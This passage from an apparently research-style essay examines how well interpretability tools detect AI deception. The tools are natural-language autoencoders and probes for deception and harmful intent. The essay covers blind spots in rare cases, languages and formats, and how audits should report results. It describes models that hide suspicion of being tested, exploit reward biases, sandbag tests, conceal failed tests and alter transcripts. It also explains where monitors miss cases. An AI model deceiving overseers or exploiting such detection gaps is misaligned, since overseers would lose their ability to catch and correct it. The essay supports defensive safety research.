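much as in an SAE, except that a paragraph of text takes the place of the list of features. This rewards descriptions for being useful to the second model, not for being true or readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped reveal when the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later studied this more systematically by reading the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript. More than 5% of transcripts showed signs of suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was suspicious. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside the company, both of which were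 conversations about designing evaluations.

However, sampling can miss brief signs. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses that ran to thousands. If suspicion shows up at 20 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 28% chance of including at least one of them. Reading every token of a long transcript isn't practical, because each token's description takes about 500 tokens to write.

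NLAs also invent details. A description of a text about Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than specific details. They also found that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so they give those claims more weight. This is reasonable, but it might give too little weight to rare concepts if those appear in only one or two descriptions.

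One experiment gives some reason for optimism about the tail. The researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these biases from made-up documents, including a fictional paper from Oxford. An NLA let the agent discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any of the model's training data, even though the NLA's own training text did not include the documents. An SAE trained on similarly general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help.

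The NLA probably succeeded because it began as a copy of the model and so inherited what the model had learned, whereas an SAE starts without that knowledge. But this success involved a single concept that researchers had deliberately taught the model, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention it. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining text, and none of the main tests compared common concepts with rare ones.

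### Why the cases that matter are in the tail

Serious misconduct is rare, so researchers have few real examples for training a detector and usually stage some instead. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) started with 306 true statements. They told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then presented a statement without its last five words as the model's own answer. Their detector was a probe that read only the activations for this unfinished statement. The statement was the same under both instructions, so the probe had to detect the effect of the instruction.

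This is a clean design, but a real case might be a long coding session in Serbian in which an agent hides a failed test without being told to deceive. The language, topic and format are all different, and the agent might deceive by leaving something out.

If the probe misses the Serbian session, the same three explanations apply as for a rare fact. The model may not represent the omission as deceptive, which corresponds to missing knowledge. It may represent the omission as deceptive, but through a different mechanism from the one it uses when told to lie. Or the signal may be the same and the probe may be reading the wrong direction, which would be a method failure.

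### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Two 2026 studies, both using Llama-3.1-8B, tested how well deception probes transfer between staged datasets. One is Bajwa and Poesio's experiment. The other, Yoo and Skapars's *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained its probe on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The table gives the probes' AUROC on datasets they had not seen.

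| Study | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Instructions to be honest or deceptive | Same answer in an honest or a deceptive situation | up to 0.99 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Instructions to be honest or deceptive | Honest or deceptive answer from the same character | up to 0.71 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Questions about insider trading | 0.87 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.71 |
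| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Deliberate failure on tests | 0.61 |

Bajwa and Poesio's probes were almost perfect on new examples of the kind they had learned from and on the first unfamiliar dataset. In both, the context determines whether an answer is deceptive. The probes scored much lower on the second unfamiliar dataset, which uses role-playing. There, the character has a reason to lie in both versions and only the answer differs. A probe that had learned to recognize a deceptive role would score both answers highly, which could explain the drop. The good result on the first unfamiliar dataset comes from only 27 scenarios. A probe for a larger model reached 0.964 on the role-playing data, so the low score doesn't mean the task is impossible.

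To check whether the information was present, Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-playing data varied most, then trained probes on the target datasets within those directions. These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95. This alone doesn't prove that the model represents deception in each case, because a new probe might detect some other difference between the honest and deceptive examples. In a more convincing test, they searched for a small set of directions that transferred well, but still trained the probe only on role-playing. With about 15 directions, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for insider trading reports and from 0.61 to 0.83 for deliberate failure.

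Much of the original weakness therefore came from the method. The probe had relied on features of the role-playing data that did not carry over, even though better directions were available. The search for them used labeled examples from the new datasets, which an auditor wouldn't have for an unknown kind of deception. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions, without any target data, the scores were 0.88 for the reports but only 0.66 for deliberate failure, which was the least familiar form of deception and gained the least.

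*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that no single one worked well for every kind of deception. Choosing the best general probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each type after seeing the results. Organizations can use this finding if they know which kind of deception they are worried about, but it doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

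### Harmful-intent probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for harmful requests have transferred better. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* found a stable direction in each of 12 models from four families, including models that researchers had modified not to refuse. The directions also worked on three harm benchmarks held out from training, and 100 examples of each class were enough to find a direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to later versions, such as a chat model. The probes' AUROC hardly changed, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees.

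In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful requests. Probes built from SAE features did worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained directly on activations, which is consistent with the SAE dictionary leaving out some of the information a probe needs.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because a working detector also needs a threshold. The study of 12 models mentions a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misconduct, then in a million conversations that classifier would catch three of the ten real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

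Thresholds also transfer less well than rankings. The study of base models and their successors found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which paired harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, shows why this problem is hard to fix by moving the threshold. Suppose harmful and harmless requests about explosives score 9 and 7, while those about lock-picking score 5 and 3. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about explosives. Raising the threshold to spare that request would miss the harmful one about lock-picking. If lock-picking is rare in the test set, the higher threshold will look better than it is.

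Safety audits can also miss problems when the language or format of the text changes. On closely matched prompts, the performance of Balani and Panda's English-trained probe fell almost to chance in Amharic. SAE features with English labels often fail to detect the labeled concept in Serbian. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can cause failures in malicious-intent probes that score 99.8% on clean text.

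Because labeled examples are scarce, detectors that don't need them are attractive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Someone still has to know which concept to look for, but a description of the concept is easier to get than several hundred real examples.

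### How an average hides a rare form

Suppose a deception detector catches 98% of common forms and 70% of rare ones. If 2% of the test cases are rare, its overall score is

0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 70% = 97.4%.

If 30% of real cases are rare, it is

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 70% = 89.6%.

The detector hasn't changed, but the share of cases it misses has quadrupled, from 2.6% to 10.4%. This could easily happen when researchers write the test cases, because they tend to write examples of the kinds of deception they think of first.

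Reporting the rare cases separately would expose the problem only if there were enough of them. A test with 1,000 cases, 2% of them rare, contains just 20 rare ones. Even if the detector catches all 20, its true miss rate could be quite high. The probability of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, where *m* is the miss rate. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

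*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If auditors test 20 rare cases and find no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate for rare cases, *m*, is 13.9%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need 299 rare cases without a miss. If rare cases remained about 2% of the test, the whole test would need about 15,000 cases. It makes more sense to collect rare cases deliberately and then weight the results by how common each form is likely to be in use.

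The formula assumes the cases are independent. A probe that fails on one insider-trading story will probably fail on most rewordings of it, so 300 rewordings do not count as 300 cases. The number of different scenarios is a safer guide to the strength of the evidence. By that standard, several results for deception probes rest on small samples.

### What an audit report should state

Badhe and colleagues recommend reporting results by frequency. They give the example of a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy that misses a rare but aggressive cancer. Audit reports should also separate results by language and format, because a form of deception common in English chats may be missing from a detector's examples of Swahili or long coding sessions.

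The table illustrates this with an invented detector. The last column is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Kind of case | Cases | Caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about test results, English | 400 | 392 | 3.6% |
| Risks left out of a report, English | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |
| False claims about test results, Swahili | 20 | 14 | 51% |
| Risks left out of a report, Swahili | 0 | – | Untested |

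The detector caught 466 of 480 cases (97%), but the table shows that this average is almost no evidence of how well it works in Swahili. The perfect score for omissions in English is also weaker evidence than the 98% for false claims, because it comes from far fewer cases.

For a misconduct detector, "frequency" should also include the number of similar examples in the detector's own training data, which auditors can count exactly. Auditors could report, for example, that the detector was trained on 500 examples of false claims about test results and no examples of omissions.

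Auditors should also report a false alarm rate for each row, measured on harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones. They should give the threshold and say whether they set it on the same data, because a threshold tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. For tools that sample a transcript, they should give the share of tokens the tool reads. These details would let a reader judge whether the Serbian coding session falls inside the range they tested.

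The range matters most when an audit finds nothing. Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who expects interpretability to be able to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on the tool. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden tendency, and that their tool never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the tendency is there anyway is

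0.10 × *m* / (0.10 × *m* + 0.90),

where *m* is again the miss rate. With a miss rate of 2%, the probability falls to 0.2%. With 30%, it is 3.2%, and with 90% it barely moves, to 9.1%. If nobody has tested the tool on that kind of tendency, *m* is unknown, and the auditors can't say how reassuring the result is.

"We found no evidence of deception" is too broad a conclusion. It would be more accurate to write that the probe flagged nothing in 5,000 English coding sessions, would probably have caught most false claims about test results, and has not been tested on omissions in other languages. A developer can act on this narrower statement by extending the tests or limiting where the model runs.

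### When several methods miss the same case

Auditors can reply that they never depend on a single detector, because they also test behavior, read the model's reasoning and search its training data. This is a good answer to false alarms. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the output of an NLA suggested that the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this by searching the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated foreign replies.

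Misses are a harder problem, because if no tool raises a suspicion, there is nothing to confirm. Combining methods then helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. Take two detectors that each catch 98% of common forms and 70% of rare ones, when 30% of real cases are rare. Each misses 10.4% overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.104², or about 1.1%, of cases. But both are weak on the same group. Even if their misses are unrelated *within* each group, both miss

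0.70 × 0.02² + 0.30 × 0.30² = 2.7%

of cases, about two and a half times as many. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second detector adds nothing and the figure is 10.4%.

Audit methods are most likely to fail together when they depend on the same examples or language. Suppose English speakers write the behavioral tests, a probe is trained on English examples, and another model that is weak in Amharic reviews the transcripts. All three could miss a dangerous reply in Amharic. Two probes trained on the same role-playing dataset could also share its quirks, even if they read different layers.

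Methods that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to catch problems that the others miss. Reading a model's written reasoning fails when the model doesn't write down what matters or when the transcript is unreliable. According to Henry's account, METR found that the agents in the July incident had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. A probe that reads activations during the run doesn't depend on the transcript. An NLA and a reader of written reasoning might both miss something that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a behavior hidden in it by training, but a probe might still detect that trigger.

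Auditors can measure the overlap by running every method on the same set of rare cases and counting the cases that every method misses. This takes little work once the cases exist. The results would also show which method to add next. If a probe and a transcript reader each miss 30 of 100 omissions, and 28 of those are missed by both, a third tool that catches half of the 28 is more useful than a better version of either.
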